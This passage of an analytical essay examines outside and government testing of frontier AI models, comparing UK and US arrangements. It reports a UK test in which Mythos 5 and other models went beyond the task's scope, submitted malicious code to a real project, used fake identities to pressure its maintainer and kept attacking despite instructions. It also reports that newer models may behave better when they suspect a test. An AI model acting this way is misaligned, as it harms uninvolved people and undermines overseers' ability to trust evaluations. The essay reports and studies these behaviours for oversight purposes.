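Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the evidence without the company's consent, but they would need expert advisers to interpret it, and the public would have to trust those advisers.

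Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted material after a delay. It says it keeps the material secret because the information would help competitors, but such information loses value quickly in a fast-moving field. The forecasts for future models would be a good place to start, since competitors would learn little from a forecast once Anthropic had released the model and published its scores. METR could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast beforehand, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Outsiders could then begin to judge the private evidence by whether its predictions came true.

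## Government testers

METR could work inside Anthropic only because the company invited it. A government could demand access by law, and it pays its own testers. But the UK and US governments still depend largely on companies' consent, although the US government has shown that it can make a company withdraw a model.

### What the UK institute receives

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had much better access than an independent researcher with a public account. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers received models at several stages of development, non-public versions and internal security information. They also worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and the company used their findings to improve its defences. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that the institute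 can switch off the filters companies use to prevent hacking. AISI also tests models from competing companies, so it can compare them under the same conditions, which a company's own staff can rarely do.

This access depends on the companies' goodwill. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic might both hold back further models.

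Anthropic's refusal came about a month after AISI published an embarrassing report on Mythos 5, so outsiders might suspect retaliation. Anthropic may instead have refused because it had paused some outside cybersecurity tests while it tightened its controls, or because it offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. But Ticong points out that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

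AISI's loss of access was temporary, and by late October it was running experiments on Mythos 5.1 with the filters off. But it had missed the period before release, when a company can still fix a problem before customers encounter it.

### The unpublished American framework

An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework about two months later but did not publish it. As of August 7, only a few participating companies had seen it, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*.

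Press reports describe some of the framework's terms. It covers models "with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The version reported in early August exempted models with downloadable weights. The framework encourages companies to share a model as close to release as possible. Thirty days would be about as long as the EU Code's 20 business days, but a company that followed this advice would give testers much less time.

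Once a company has shared a model, its employees are reportedly no longer allowed to use it. The AI researcher John Schulman observed that companies might therefore run earlier, less safe versions internally. If the framework applies only to models that a company plans to release, government testers could also miss the internal models that worried staff in November.

Government access adds to the secrecy because outsiders, who already could not see a company's evidence, also cannot see the rules officials use to judge it. When a model goes on sale after a government review, outsiders do not know whether it passed a demanding test or whether officials had any power to stop the sale.

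In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). They included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The coalition accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a sceptic of AI regulation, had argued in August that the government might need to classify its test questions but had no good reason to hide how the programme works. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

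### The June withdrawal order

The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

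In the spring, the White House had only asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no clear threshold for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. The June order had a legal basis in export rules, which outsiders could at least read and use to argue about whether the rules apply to an AI model.

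They could not judge from those rules whether the order was necessary, because that depended on what officials feared foreign users could do with the models and on what changed in the 19 days before the models returned. Officials may have found a real weakness that Anthropic then fixed. They may also have overreacted, or wanted to pressure a company that the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. The dates fit all of these explanations. A short public statement of the type of danger, the evidence for it and the changes that satisfied officials would help outsiders choose between them, while giving attackers little useful information.

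### The US centre and the White House

The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported in November that the White House's influence over CAISSI was growing. Two unnamed former officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months.

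The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but earlier reporting makes the account more believable. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months before October. Three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to the two officials.

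Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but the possibility affects how much weight a finding deserves. In the earlier example, a clean report from a strict evaluator lowered a reader's estimate that a company had a serious flaw from 50% to 18%. If officials quietly turned half of that evaluator's critical reports into clean ones, a clean report would lower the estimate only to 39%. A critical report would be as informative as before, because officials would have removed true and false alarms in equal proportion.

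That calculation assumes that officials want to protect the industry. If they wanted to punish a particular company, readers should be more cautious about critical reports on its models. Given the administration's dispute with Anthropic, a reader might reasonably worry that officials would protect most companies but punish Anthropic. An informal reporting line makes that worry harder to resolve because it may leave no public record of who asked for what.

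CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so for now there are few findings to interpret. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Some people think a closer link to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Buying the twenty unpublished software flaws that Chris Canal priced for a single cybersecurity test would use up 10–20% of that.

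### Two accounts of the UK's July test

In July 2026, while AISI was testing several models on a hacking challenge, some of them targeted people who had nothing to do with it. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI disclosed the incident on August 4. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), states that a few researchers at each organisation could study the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted versions.

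| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Models went beyond the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs |
| Why | A persistent model, a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, open internet access and no live monitoring; the model also reasoned badly about whether its targets were real | Failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour |
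| How serious | More severe than AISI had anticipated, but with no evidence of real-world harm | "A severe form of dishonesty" that affected real people and organisations |
| Why newer models behaved better | Perhaps partly because they suspected a test of their alignment | Better training |

The accounts agree on the basic facts. Of the ten runs AISI counted, nine involved Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate is 8% across AISI's total of 122 runs, which includes every model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) uses only Mythos 5's runs, which gives 21%. Anthropic therefore highlighted the less flattering figure. Outside the two organizations, the maintainer saw the malicious code, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms.

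AISI took some of the blame for the test's design. It had deliberately allowed internet access, had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and had misconfigured some runs, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. But AISI found that the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

One lenient explanation was that Mythos 5 thought its targets were fictional characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident on a simulated internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial, even after 16 such edits. But when they asked it separately, after about four edits it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person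 and was out of scope. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

A mistaken belief is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model finds bad reasons to conclude that whatever completes its task is acceptable. In the replays, though, a model that suspected a simulation would have been right. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it suspected one too often. Six of the seven models they included, two of them from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. Anthropic would have struggled to establish this without AISI's access to a competitor's models.

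AISI had full transcripts and the model's unedited reasoning, but it could not determine how training had produced the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that Mythos 5's alignment training might work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, but they would have needed detailed information about the training to find out.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) highlights the disagreement about newer models, which matters more for future risk. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. Better training could explain this, but so could the newer model suspecting that it was being tested. If Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and Mythos 5.1 was no better except that it always behaved when it suspected one,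 Mythos 5.1 would need to suspect a test in only about 63% of runs to produce the same fall. Readers cannot tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test without knowing how often the model suspected one.

The two accounts of how serious the incident was differ mostly in emphasis. Deceiving a maintainer affects a real person even if it causes no lasting damage. Each organisation had a reason to blame the other, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first statement, in August, focused on how to evaluate AI agents safely. By October, the company was calling its own model's conduct severely dishonest, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organisations admitted things that reflected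 badly on them, which makes their accounts more credible.

Their agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations, because they discussed their findings as they worked. AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR could add most by examining the evidence on newer models, where the two accounts differ.

### The two countries compared

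| Question | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers? | The government, though companies decide which models to share | The government, with growing White House involvement; sharing is officially voluntary |
| What may they see? | Unedited reasoning and, in the past, development versions and internal security information | Models up to 30 days before release; the other terms are unpublished |
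| What may they run? | Tests of their own design, with companies' hacking filters off | Unpublished |
| What may they publish? | Detailed findings, including their own mistakes, with sensitive details removed | Unclear, but CAISSI has stopped publishing |
| Who can check them? | METR, in the case of the July test | No known outside reviewer |

The British arrangement gives critics far more information than the American one. Its main weakness is that a company can refuse to share its next model. The American government has much more power over companies, as the June order showed, but outsiders have little means of judging how well it uses that power.

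### The case for confidential testing

Some government testing has to be secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build one. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons that a university could not lawfully hold. They have no product to sell, and a government, unlike METR or Apollo, can force a company to act on its testers' findings.

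But officials may have political reasons to soften or exaggerate a finding, and they can depend on companies almost as much as private evaluators do. AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 even though it is part of a national government. If the tests and the rules are both secret, critics cannot tell good judgement from favouritism, and they have no more to examine in an official's reassurance than in a company employee's.

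The security argument justifies much less secrecy than the American framework has. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the "selective disclosure" that Canada's AI safety institute has argued for. Evaluators would state the purpose and method of a test clearly but withhold dangerous details, such as data about biological weapons or ways around safeguards. Under this approach, the US government could publish its definition of a covered model, the types of risk it tests for, and the name of the official who decides what happens next. For each model, it could add the date testers received it and whether they asked for changes. Critics could then check whether the government had followed its own rules without seeing the test questions.
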